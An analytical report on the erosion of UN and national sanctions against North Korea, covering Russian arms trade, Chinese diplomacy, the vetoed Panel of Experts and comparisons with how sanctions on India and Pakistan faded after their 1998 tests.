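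North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia in late 2024, and South Korea's military estimated that over 3,000 more followed in early 2025. North Korea and Russia admitted the deployment in April 2025.

In return, Russia has supplied at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones, along with other short-range air defences and signal-jamming equipment. It has also shared data on how North Korea's missiles performed in Ukraine, which has helped improve their guidance. It delivers oil above the UN limit, and it has let North Korean banks under UN sanctions hold rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a region of Georgia that Russian troops occupy. There is no reliable public figure for the total value of this support, much of which is goods and expertise. The missile data may be worth more to North Korea than the money.

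### Trade with China

"Evasion" describes North Korea's trade with China less well than it describes the other channels, because much of that trade is legal. The Security Council never banned ordinary consumer goods, and in 2023 more than half of North Korea's declared exports to China were wigs, false eyelashes and similar products. According to media reports cited by Security Council Report, trade between the two countries returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025.

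All ten resolutions were already in force in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. So the recovery has undone the damage from the closed border, but most of the damage from the sanctions remains.

### What still bites

The limits on bulky goods work best. Coal, iron ore and seafood are hard to hide and cheap for their weight, and textile factories need buyers who place regular orders. North Korea's recorded exports in 2025 were about $2.35 billion below their 2016 level. The oil cap is weaker, though imports of refined oil are still somewhat below their 2016 level. The arms embargo has failed to stop arms trade with Russia, which can veto any response by the Security Council because it is a permanent member.

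Evasion costs North Korea money and limits its freedom of action. Brokers and smugglers take a share, exchanges freeze part of what hackers steal, and coal sells below the market price. The government also depends on a handful of countries for nearly everything, and Russian demand for shells could shrink when the war in Ukraine ends. North Korean soldiers have suffered more, with reports of severe losses in the Russian region of Kursk in early 2025.

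The strongest argument that the sanctions have failed is that North Korea has replaced the money it lost. On paper, the $2 billion stolen in 2025 almost makes up for the lost exports, and the $2.4 billion that the Binance thieves still held would cover about one more year. If the sanctions were meant to starve the weapons programme of cash, they have come close to failure. In October 2026, after new American, Australian and EU sanctions over hacking and overseas labour, North Korea's foreign ministry said that pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

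But "partly evaded" is more accurate, for two reasons. The export bans closed mines and factories that had employed ordinary people, and the thefts have not reopened them; the stolen money goes to the government. North Korea would also probably keep stealing if the sanctions ended, since it was robbing banks and exchanges before the Council banned most of its exports. It could then have income from both exports and theft, and could spend the stolen money more easily.

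## Are other governments coming to accept North Korea's nuclear weapons?

North Korea's weapons have gained no new legal status, and every UN sanction on the country is still in force. But several governments now deal with North Korea as though it will keep its weapons. Russia signed a defence treaty with it in 2024. China has stopped mentioning denuclearisation in its accounts of meetings with Kim Jong Un, and President Trump talks about the arsenal as a fact while trying to arrange another summit.

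### Recognition, relief and acceptance in practice

Legally recognizing North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT would require amending the treaty's 1967 cutoff date. A government could still declare North Korea's arsenal legitimate, which would matter politically but would not change the treaty.

Relief from sanctions is a separate decision, which the Security Council makes for the UN's measures and each government makes for its own.

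A government can accept North Korea's nuclear weapons in practice without formally deciding to, while its diplomats still call for disarmament. It does so when it deals with North Korea on the assumption that the weapons will stay, for example by signing a defence treaty with it or by negotiating limits on the arsenal instead of its removal.

Pakistan won relief from sanctions in 2001 and India gained access to nuclear trade in 2008, though neither became a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea has gained a good deal of acceptance in practice, but the UN Security Council has not eased its sanctions on the country.

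### How one veto ended the monitoring

Each year the UN Security Council had to renew its Panel of Experts, a group of eight specialists, and it had done so unanimously for 14 years. In February 2024 the United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, proposed extending the panel for another year.

Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the bargaining that followed. China asked for fewer reports and wanted the Council's sanctions committee, on which it sits, to endorse the Panel's findings before they reached the Council. Russia proposed a "sunset clause" that would end the sanctions themselves unless the Council renewed them every year. The final draft left out the sunset clause, but it made the Panel's mid-year report confidential and declared the Council ready to review by April 2025 whether the sanctions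 were still appropriate.

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution to extend the mandate of the Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for the draft, and China abstained. The Panel's mandate ran out on 30 April.

Russia was able to end the Panel alone by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, which was due to expire. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they remain in force unless the Security Council passes a new resolution to lift them, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The sunset clause would have let any permanent member end all the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. Accepting it might have saved the Panel for a year, but at the risk of losing the sanctions the Panel monitored.

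Russia's representative told the Council that the sanctions were "detached from reality", had failed to achieve their aims and had burdened ordinary North Koreans, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. He also called the Panel biased. The American representative replied that the Panel had started to report on Russia's own breaches, and South Korea's representative compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

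The timing favours the American explanation. Russia had voted for the Panel every year until it began buying North Korean weapons in September 2023. Its complaint that the sanctions had no end date was more than a pretext, since China made it too, but the draft already offered a review. On 11 April Russia promised its own draft. According to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024), this draft would have extended the Panel for a year if the Council also agreed that the sanctions needed updating. The Council did not adopt it, and the Panel expired.

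### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Their *Joint Statement on Establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave it the task of publishing "information based on rigorous inquiry" into breaches. The MSMT does not need the Council's permission, so Russia and China cannot veto its work, but it therefore has less standing than the Panel. The Council had urged every UN member to cooperate with the Panel, but no resolution mentions the MSMT.

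The 11 governments regard the monitoring team as second best to the Panel. When they published the team's report on North Korean hacking in October 2025, they asked the Council to restore the Panel "in the same strength and structure", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The Council has not done so.

The Security Council's sanctions committee on North Korea still exists but is not very active. As late as August 2026 it had no chair for the year, because Council members could not agree on who should run which committee, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). China and Russia have also blocked Council statements about North Korean missile launches. The sanctions still bind every UN member, but the Council does little to enforce them.

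### Russia's new ally

In June 2024, less than two months after the Panel closed, Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that commits each to help defend the other. Russia had voted for all ten sanctions resolutions, which were meant to make North Korea disarm, but it was now promising to defend the country while it still had nuclear weapons. That September Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korea's denuclearisation a closed issue.

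Russia and North Korea appear to be planning a long partnership. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, reportedly went to Pyongyang on 26 April 2026 to negotiate military cooperation for 2027 to 2031, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026). A plan of that length suggests that Russia does not intend to observe the arms embargo again after the war in Ukraine ends.

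Four days later the Council met to mark two years without the Panel. The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, reminded members that the sanctions "remain in place" (United Nations transcript, *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzya, called for easing them and described North Korea as a "close neighbor" (Financial News, *Russia Urges Easing of UN Sanctions on North Korea*, 2026). On 24 September Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko said Russia consistently favoured a review of the "open-ended and inhumane" sanctions (the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *МИД РФ*, 2026).

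Russia has gone further towards accepting North Korea's nuclear weapons than any other permanent member of the Security Council. But it still asks the Council to revise the sanctions, and so concedes that they apply. Renouncing them openly would set a precedent that other governments could use against resolutions Russia values, so breaking them quietly does Russia less harm.

### China's silence

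China's position is harder to judge, because the evidence is mostly what official statements leave out. The statements issued after each of the five meetings between Xi Jinping and Kim in 2018 and 2019 mentioned denuclearisation, according to The Korea Herald's *Kim returns with symbolic recognition — and China’s silence on denuclearization*. The official accounts of their meetings in Beijing in September 2025, in Pyongyang in June 2026 and in Beijing on 1 December 2026 did not. China's 2025 policy paper on arms control also left it out as a goal for the peninsula.

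When a reporter asked in June whether China still wanted denuclearisation, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said only that China's position had "continuity and stability" (ABC Color, *Xi elude la desnuclearización en su viaje a Pionyang*, 2026). A month earlier the White House had announced that Trump and Xi shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea, but China did not say so in its account of their meeting. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the American claim false.

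The December meeting took place during the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Kim received a 21-gun salute, and Xi called for easier cross-border travel and more trade. Trade between the two countries reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, up 17.9 percent on a year earlier and the highest for that period since 2017, according to Chinese customs data cited in CNA's *What Kim’s state visit reveals about China’s evolving priorities on North Korea*.

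China's ambassador argued at the Council on 30 April that the resolutions contain "reversibility clauses" that allow the Council to adjust them, The Dong-A Ilbo reports. The resolutions do allow the Council to strengthen, modify, suspend or lift its measures, but they tie any change to North Korea's compliance, and North Korea has been enlarging its arsenal. China has a better argument for the draft it has sponsored with Russia since October 2021, which would ease sanctions affecting civilian life. Nothing prevents the Council from doing that on humanitarian grounds.

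Some analysts in Seoul interpret the silence as consent. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University told The Korea Herald that China's support could amount to tacit acceptance of the North as a nuclear-weapon state. Zheng Jiyong of Tianjin Foreign Studies University disagrees. He describes Beijing's approach as "stabilisation first, denuclearisation later". He says Beijing thinks that insisting on disarmament is impractical and would push the United States, Japan and South Korea closer together, but it does not want other countries to treat North Korea's nuclear status as normal.

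China also has reasons to dislike the weapons. *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* (Feng, 2026) quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that a stronger North Korean arsenal strengthens American alliances and encourages America's allies to seek better weapons, perhaps nuclear ones. Kim visited an enrichment plant days before he left for Beijing, and a weapons factory before Xi's trip in June. Zhao takes these visits as signals to Xi that the arsenal is not negotiable. Kim would hardly need to send them if China had already agreed.

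Competition with Russia probably explains much of the change. If China raised disarmament now, it would lose influence in Pyongyang and gain nothing, because Kim has another patron.

### Washington's two messages

American diplomats and the American president have been describing different policies. The diplomats have been consistent:

- In November 2025 a joint fact sheet by Trump and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, repeated their commitment to the North's "complete denuclearisation".
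- In June 2026, just after Xi's visit to Pyongyang, the State Department restated the goal, which Financial News' *Xi Jinping Erases North Korea's Denuclearization, While the United States Reaffirms It* (2026) reads as an answer to Xi's silence.
- On 28 October 2026 the United States joined the other MSMT governments and the EU in calling for "complete, verifiable, and irreversible denuclearization".

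Trump's own language is looser. He has called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power" and a "nuclear state", and by May 2026 he had raised the possibility of sanctions relief. He presented his August count of 57 warheads as evidence that he could manage the threat. He also ordered the Pentagon to shrink a large exercise with South Korea, citing his good relationship with Kim, according to CNA's *Trump’s ‘57 nukes’ assessment and the hollowing out of North Korean denuclearisation*.

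Calling a country a nuclear power can be just a description. SIPRI counts North Korea's warheads every year without approving of them. The label becomes acceptance when policy follows from it, and some of the Trump administration's documents suggest that this is happening. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 did not mention North Korea, whereas Trump's first strategy, in 2017, named it 16 times. Every president since 2003 had included ending the nuclear threat from North Korea in that document, according to Avaz's *Trampova nova sigurnosna strategija izostavlja Sjevernu Koreju, rastu nade u obnovu pregovora*, which relays a Reuters report.

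Trump went to Asia in November 2026 hoping to see Kim, but Kim did not meet him. According to a Wall Street Journal report of 21 November, as summarised in Tehran Times' *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump outreach*, American officials floated a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices, and a joint statement that would avoid the demand for denuclearisation in return for limits on testing. Tehran Times is an Iranian newspaper hostile to Washington, and its summary is second-hand. If it is accurate, the administration was willing to drop the demand for denuclearisation less than a month after signing a statement that repeated it. That would be a clear step towards accepting North Korea's nuclear weapons in practice, though not towards formally recognising them.

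In the same month the United States declined to support the UN's annual resolution on North Korean human rights, for the first time in 21 years. It objected to references to the International Criminal Court, although it had let similar ones pass the year before, according to Jooheon Kim's *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights* (2026). The Trump administration's quarrel with the court is enough to explain the decision, though Trump may have wanted to please Pyongyang.

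### South Korea and the other sanctioning governments

South Korea has the most to lose from acceptance, since it is within range of all the North's weapons. In August 2026, when journalists asked its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, about Trump's figure, he repeated that Seoul does not recognise the North as a nuclear state. After Kim's December visit, President Lee's office said that it did not believe China had endorsed the North's position, and that Seoul had warned Beijing more than once that playing down the issue could look like approval.

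Lee is also trying to reopen talks, and he chooses his words accordingly. Shortly before the Beijing summit he called the North's weapons a "defense of last resort", according to the Korea Times editorial *China must commit to NK denuclearization* (2026). The phrase explains why Kim wants the weapons without conceding that he may keep them, but South Korean critics of engagement can easily hear it as a concession.

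The October statement by the MSMT governments and the EU came with new penalties. The EU sanctioned three people and four organisations on 12 October, Australia two people and two organisations on 23 October, and the United States ten people and one organisation on 28 October, according to *한·미 등 11개국·EU, 北 비핵화·대북제재 이행 촉구* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The signatories urged all UN members, "particularly permanent members of the Security Council", to carry out the resolutions in full (*S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, The Korea Times, 2026).

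These measures show that the governments have not given up, but the measures are small. The three rounds together named 22 people and organisations, whereas the Council's resolutions of 2016 and 2017 targeted whole industries. Governments that expected North Korea to disarm soon would probably try something larger, though Russia and China now make that impossible at the UN.

### What Kim wants

North Korea's foreign ministry replied on 31 October that the statement was another attempt to deny the "constitutional status of our state", The Korea Times reported. Kim had told his parliament on 24 March that nuclear status was an "irreversible course", according to the opinion article *Urgent Need for Creditable Negotiations About North Korea’s Nuclear Status* (2026). In late November he said that North Korea would "never seek the recognition and approval of anyone".

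In February 2026, however, Kim offered the United States a choice between peaceful coexistence, if it respected North Korea's nuclear status, and "eternal confrontation". The two statements are compatible if he cares less about legal status than about a change in American behaviour. Feng expects him to ask Trump to accept his weapons before they meet, and to end the UN sanctions afterwards. Legal recognition would add little to that, because the sanctions cost him export income every year, while his lack of legal status under the NPT does him almost no harm.

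Kim's bargaining position is also stronger than it was at Hanoi in 2019. Since then he has gained a Russian alliance, a larger arsenal and better relations with China. Andrei Lankov, a professor at Kookmin University in Seoul, thinks American military action against Iran in 2026 confirmed the North Korean belief that only nuclear weapons guarantee a country's security.

### How far has acceptance gone?

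Those who think acceptance is well under way can point to changes in the policies of the three powers that matter most. In 2017 Russia, China and the United States voted for sanctions meant to force North Korea to disarm. By December 2026 Russia had an alliance with North Korea, China had left disarmament out of three summits in a row, and the American president was seeking a meeting where disarmament might not come up. Some commentators want Washington to go further. In *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*, Croucher (2026) argues that it should pursue arms control instead of demanding disarmament, because that demand has not stopped Kim from building more warheads.

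The case against this reading is that no sanctions resolution has been repealed or loosened, and Kim came home from Beijing without a promise of relief. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim's Beijing visit was a balancing act between China and Russia* reports that China signalled no change in enforcement. Chung Eun-yi of the Korea Institute for National Unification says Chinese officials have told her for years that they observe the sanctions, though she adds that "they are only opening the back door". While the Western allies and Japan still refuse to drop their demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, its banks and exporters remain shut out of most of the world economy.

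In practice, Russia has gone far toward accepting North Korea's nuclear weapons, China accepts them quietly, and the United States does so inconsistently. Sanctions relief has hardly begun, and recognition of North Korea as a nuclear state has not begun. A bargain that combined acceptance in practice with sanctions relief would be new. For example, North Korea could freeze testing in return for the lifting of some UN sanctions, with disarmament left as a distant goal.

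Russia and China would almost certainly vote for a resolution easing sanctions on North Korea. If the United States proposed it, only Britain or France could stop it, and they would have to veto what Trump presented as an American peace plan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group members that objected to India's exemption in 2008 gave way in a similar position. For now, Kim's refusal to meet Trump in November is a bigger obstacle to sanctions relief than any Security Council vote.

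## Why did punishment fade faster in some cases than in others?

India and Pakistan got their first sanctions relief within ten weeks of testing, and the United States lifted its last sanctions for the tests in under three and a half years. North Korea still faces every UN sanction after 20 years. This difference probably arose mainly because the United States could end its own sanctions without other governments' agreement, and because it came to want things from India and Pakistan that mattered more to it than the tests.

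| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main senders | United States; Japan and other aid donors; the G8 on international loans | Same as India | UN Security Council, binding all members; the United States and its allies separately |
| Legal form | US law triggered by a test, with no clause for ending the sanctions | Same, plus older US laws on enrichment and on possessing a bomb | Ten UN resolutions with no expiry date, plus national sanctions |
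| First easing, from the first test of 1998 or 2006 | 64 days | 47 days | UN: none. US: about eight months |
| End of the sanctions for testing | 3 years 4 months, by waiver | Almost 3 years 4 months, by waiver | UN: none after 20 years |
| Concessions | Halt to tests; tighter export controls; later, inspection of 14 reactors in return for nuclear trade | Halt to tests; tighter export controls; later, help with the war in Afghanistan | Reactor closed from 2007 to 2013; no nuclear test since 2017 |
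| Position in 2026 | No general sanctions; can buy reactors and fuel abroad | No general sanctions; narrow ones on its missile programme | All UN sanctions in force; Russia breaks them and China enforces them loosely |

The American sanctions on India were shorter than average. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) found that American sanctions last eight years on average and UN sanctions seven. Pakistan's lasted 11 years if counted from the 1990 aid cut-off. Sanctions also usually end without full success. GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a summary of the same German research project, reports that the target does everything the sender asked in fewer than a third of cases.

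The table counts legal changes, but sanctions can also lose their effect without anyone lifting them. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but Attia and Grauvogel report that it has practically no effect on European arms sales there. The sanctions on North Korea are eroding in the same way, but they have eroded much less so far, since the country's recorded exports are still far below their 2016 level.

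### The sender's own exporters

The United States first lifted the sanctions that cost American sellers the most. Congress exempted credit for wheat in July 1998, and Clinton restored Export-Import Bank finance that November. The bank had estimated that the ban on its finance immediately affected about $500 million of American exports to India and might have affected $3.5 billion more, according to Morrow and Carriere. The bans on arms sales and military financing, which hurt fewer American voters, lasted until 2001. North Korea had no lobby of American sellers in Washington, because Americans had barely traded with it since 1950.

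Researchers use the term "sanctions fatigue" for the way voters and firms become less willing to bear the cost of sanctions at home as it attracts more attention over time. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) also describes an opposite tendency, in which a government that has spent money and reputation on sanctions may keep them because ending them without success would waste the investment. Congress had invested very little in the 1998 sanctions, since they took effect automatically under a law passed years earlier.

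China is the main evidence against the idea that sanctions fade because businesses lose money. Its companies had the most to lose, yet it voted in 2017 to ban most of what they bought from North Korea. Chinese traders could not vote the government out, and some turned to smuggling instead. Lost business also does not explain why Bush waived the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001.

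The US wheat exemption comes close to separating the effect of commercial pressure from that of friendship. It helped American exporters, but mainly with sales to Pakistan, which Washington had little reason to favour because it had not needed Pakistan since the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

### What the target could offer

Pakistan's history is the best evidence that usefulness to the United States matters, because Washington lifted and reimposed sanctions while Pakistan's nuclear programme kept advancing. The United States stopped aid in 1979, resumed it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, stopped it again in 1990 after they had left, and resumed it in 2001 when American forces went to war there. Pakistan remained outside the NPT throughout and was sanctioned under both military and elected governments.

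Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, found a similar pattern across many countries. They separated sanctions that ended because the target complied from those that ended because the sender gave up. Senders were more likely to give up if they were politically aligned with the target or had a new leader, while targets were more likely to comply if their economies were weak and their politics unstable.

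India fits the finding about senders. By 1999 some members of Congress saw it as a partner against China, and Senator Brownback complained that Washington rewarded China while punishing India, as Hathaway recounts. When George W. Bush took office in 2001, he wanted the sanctions lifted. Pakistan fits the finding about targets less well. It was close to default in 1998 and had a coup in 1999, but it conceded little beyond an end to testing.

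In October 1999, Congress let Clinton waive the sanctions on Pakistan, even though Pakistan had just fought India at Kargil and its army had seized power that week. Usefulness cannot explain this decision. Hathaway points to American officials' fears that an economic collapse would strengthen radical Islamists, or that a bankrupt Pakistan would sell nuclear technology to Iran. Similar fears limited the pressure on North Korea, where China would not cut off crude oil and risk a collapse on its border. Since fear of collapse eased the pressure on both countries, it does not explain why sanctions lasted much longer against one than the other.

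Russia's conduct since 2023 looks much like America's in 2001, except that Russia had no power to waive the sanctions and broke them instead. It had voted for all ten resolutions on North Korea, but stopped observing them when it needed ammunition. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites an estimate by the Open Source Centre that sanctioned Russian ships have carried 8 million to 11 million rounds from North Korea since mid-2023. It also cites a South Korean institute's count of 21,000 North Korean personnel sent to Russia by December 2025.

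If punishment fades because the punished country is useful, it should return when that country is no longer needed. It did for Pakistan in 1990. After American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, it returned only in part, as sanctions on missile developers and suppliers. Another test will be whether Russia observes the arms embargo on North Korea again after the war in Ukraine.

### A powerful protector

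North Korea has been under sanctions longer than India or Pakistan, even though China and Russia have shielded it from new UN sanctions since 2017 and from the full effect of the old ones.

Research on "black knights", countries that help a target get round sanctions, suggests why punishment faded faster in some cases. According to the studies that Grauvogel and Attia survey, this help makes the sanctions easier to withstand, so the target has less reason to concede. If the countries imposing the sanctions also refuse to give up, the weakened sanctions can last indefinitely.

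The evidence on enforcement supports this. When China cooperated in 2017 and 2018, North Korea's recorded exports collapsed. After Russia ended the UN monitoring, researchers counted many more foreign port calls by sanctioned ships.

Pakistan complicates the argument that a powerful protector makes sanctions fade faster. China helped it build missiles and reactors, but American sanctions on Pakistan rose and fell with events in Afghanistan, with no obvious link to that help. China could not veto an American law, and in 1998 it did not replace the IMF dollars that Pakistan needed. Protection therefore seems to matter most when the protector has a vote on the sanctions or can supply what they withhold. It would be useful to compare targets of UN sanctions that have a friend among the Security Council's permanent members with targets that do not. If this is right, those without one should either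 concede sooner or suffer more.

### The treaty and the target's record

North Korea signed the NPT, left it and then tested, whereas India and Pakistan never signed. The Security Council condemned the South Asian tests in 1998 but imposed no penalty. It imposed mandatory sanctions on North Korea within five days of that country's 2006 test.

The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and American law imposed the same penalties on all three countries for testing, regardless of their treaty status. The sanctions on Pakistan did not return even after A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales came to light. Those sales did count against Pakistan in 2008, when the United States refused it the exemption from nuclear trade rules that Washington had won for India.

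Iran's case suggests that sanctions can end even for a treaty member that has broken the rules. The IAEA found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and the Council imposed sanctions from 2006. The UN, the EU and the United States ended their nuclear-related sanctions when the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment, took effect (Attia and Grauvogel). The United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018.

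The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made it easier to build a coalition against North Korea, and it gave wavering governments a legal reason to join. But North Korea was also hostile to the United States, and it is hard to separate the effect of that hostility from the effect of the treaty. A country that broke the treaty and tested a bomb while being useful to Washington would help separate the two, but there has never been one.

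### Type of government and threats to neighbours

Unlike North Korea, a hereditary dictatorship, India was a democracy, and its friends in Congress often said so. Hathaway reports that Representative Gary Ackerman called sanctions "too blunt a weapon" to use against "a sister democracy such as India".

Pakistan fits this explanation badly. It had an elected government when the Glenn sanctions began and a military one when they ended. The coup brought a separate ban on aid, but Congress removed it two years later, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

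Threats to neighbours explain a little more of the difference, but threats to the country imposing sanctions, or to its allies, may matter more. India and Pakistan threatened each other, and Congress passed the open-ended waiver a few months after they fought at Kargil. North Korea threatens South Korea and Japan, which are American allies, host American troops and take part in the sanctions. Its missiles can probably also reach the United States.

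Scholars disagree about how much a change of leader matters. In *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, McGillivray and Stam (2004) studied 47 cases and found that a new leader made sanctions more likely to end only when the change happened in a non-democratic country, whether sender or target. Attia and colleagues found that new leaders in sender countries make retreat more likely, and did not limit this finding to non-democracies. They used newer data and counted retreat separately from success, which may explain part of the difference.

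Bush's arrival in 2001 fits the newer study. North Korea does not fit the older one, because the Council tightened the sanctions 13 months after Kim Jong Un took over in December 2011. A single exception does not refute a tendency, but it shows that a general pattern is a weak guide to a particular dictatorship.

### Why the law without an exit ended first

Congress passed the first relief from the Glenn Amendment sanctions nine weeks after the first Indian test, even though the amendment had no clause for ending them and Congress had to pass new legislation. This early relief runs against the pattern found by Hatipoğlu (2013) in *A story of institutional misfit*, that American sanctions imposed by law outlast those imposed by executive order because more people must agree before they can change.

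Requiring several parties to agree before a law can change protects the law only if one of them wants to keep it. In 1998 the president wanted more freedom, the farm states wanted sales, and few members of Congress wanted to defend the sanctions. Senator Glenn did, but he held up a broader waiver for only six days. The sponsors also attached the later waivers to spending bills that Congress had to pass, so opponents could not easily block them separately.

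The lack of a clear way to end the sanctions may even have hastened their easing. By late June 1998 Senate leaders had set up an 18-member group, led by Mitch McConnell and Joseph Biden, to study how well sanctions worked. The majority leader, Trent Lott, said that senators on both sides worried about imposing sanctions with "not a clear way of ending those", according to Hathaway. Waivers also suited Congress because they left the law in place, so members could still claim to oppose nuclear tests while the president took responsibility for easing the sanctions.

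Hatipoğlu's pattern holds better for the Pressler Amendment, another American law, which cost American farmers and banks much less than the Glenn sanctions did. It blocked most aid to Pakistan from 1990 and, although Congress softened it, continued to block military aid until 2001. Sanctions that aren't based on a specific law can also last, since presidents often declare a national emergency, impose sanctions and keep them in place indefinitely, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication.

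The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea are harder to end because any of the five permanent members can veto relief. China and Russia first proposed relief in December 2019, but the United States, Britain and France have wanted to keep the sanctions. But those three cannot make Russia inspect its ships or refuse North Korean shells.

As a result, nobody can repeal the rules or fully enforce them. They still have some effect, because a bank or shipping company in most countries risks punishment for ignoring them. The Council's committee also keeps its blacklist up to date, and amended an entry on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

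The best evidence that legal form matters comes from North Korea. In 2007 and 2008 the United States helped return the country's frozen money, lifted some trade restrictions and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, but the UN sanctions did not change. The target, its government and its treaty record were the same for both sets of sanctions, so they do not explain why only the sanctions that Washington controlled were eased. The comparison is imperfect because Washington did not press the Security Council to lift its sanctions.

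The Council designed sanctions relief differently for Iran. When it agreed to lift sanctions under the 2015 deal, it let any party to the deal restore them through a procedure that a veto could not stop. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in September 2025, although Russia and China reject the result. In North Korea's case, a permanent member can veto the relief itself.

### Why some coalitions hold

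The statistics did not show that sanctions work better when more countries join them, though most scholars once assumed so. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, traced this to enforcement. Countries that agree to help are tempted to backslide, and a target that expects backsliding will wait. He found that support from an international organisation makes a coalition much sturdier. It does this more by giving members information about each other, some help with the cost, and an argument against lobbyists at home than by punishing them. He concluded that without such support, a country does better imposing sanctions alone.

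The coalition of 1998 was fragile because no organisation held its members to their aid cuts or their opposition to loans. Hathaway adds that the weak response abroad gave Congress less reason to close loopholes in US sanctions. The case differs from Drezner's account in that the United States, which led the effort, was among the first to retreat, while Japan kept its freeze on new loans until October 2001.

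The coalition against North Korea had UN backing and lasted much longer. Its Panel of Experts told governments who was cheating, which is the role Drezner describes. But an organisation has trouble restraining a member that can veto its decisions, and the arrangement broke down when one such member began buying North Korean weapons.

Smaller groups may be better at sustaining sanctions. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute* (2014) argues that bodies such as the EU should be far better than the UN at getting their members to cooperate. The 11 governments that now monitor the sanctions on North Korea seem to support this. The EU, Australia and the United States announced new penalties within 16 days of each other in October 2026, well inside the 90 days that CSIS's *The Coordination Gap*, a study of the G7 countries, uses to define coordinated sanctions.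 But a small group achieves unity by leaving out countries that disagree, in this case North Korea's two most important partners.

The design of sanctions also seems to affect how long they last. Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, examined 399 cases and found that sanctions lasted longer when the sender invested in monitoring or changed its goals, and ended sooner when it set clear conditions for lifting them. North Korea fits the finding on monitoring, but the Glenn Amendment sanctions ended quickly even though they had no conditions for lifting them. It is also uncertain whether monitoring itself prolongs sanctions, because governments are more likely to set up a monitoring body for a dispute they expect to last.

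### How little three cases can prove

Three cases are too few to rank this many explanations. India and Pakistan are also closer to one case than two, because the sanctions on them began in the same month under the same law, and the same Congress loosened them with the same bills.

North Korea differs from India and Pakistan in almost every respect. It had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, threatened American allies, bought little from the United States, had two protectors on the Security Council and faced UN sanctions. Any of these differences could explain why its sanctions lasted, and comparing the countries cannot by itself show which one did. The legal form of the sanctions may also be a result of the other differences, since the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on North Korea and not on India partly because North Korea had fewer friends and a worse record.

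Comparisons within one country are more reliable because fewer other factors change. Pakistan's treatment over 22 years shows the effect of its usefulness to the United States, and North Korea's treatment in 2007 and 2008 shows the effect of the sanctions' legal form. Even these comparisons don't fully isolate one cause. During those 22 years, Pakistan went from a suspected bomb programme to a tested weapon, and American law changed several times.

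The larger studies cover many more cases, but most of those cases concern coups, wars and human rights. Governments may be slower to forgive a nuclear test, which cannot be undone, than a coup that ends with an election.

An agreement between Trump and Kim would provide a better test. If Washington eased its own sanctions on North Korea but Britain or France kept the UN sanctions in place, the legal form of the UN sanctions would look like the main reason they had lasted. If the Security Council lifted them within months, the more likely reason would be that the United States had wanted to keep them.

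## Does fading punishment mean that the threat of sanctions deters no one?

The threat of sanctions probably still deters some governments. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested despite it, but we cannot tell from their cases how many others it deterred. The main study of the question, by the American political scientist Nicholas Miller, found that sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme once it has begun, but that the threat of them has kept countries that depend on the United States from starting one. Iran is harder to interpret because it never built a weapon, but Israel and the United States have also bombed it in two wars since June 2025.

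### Who ends up under sanctions

A government that expects the harm from sanctions to outweigh the value of a bomb has good reason never to start a weapons program. One that starts anyway has usually decided that it can withstand the sanctions. So the countries under sanctions are mostly the ones that the threat was least likely to deter, which researchers call a selection effect. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed Miller's work, compares this to speeding fines, where counting the tickets does not show how many drivers slowed down.

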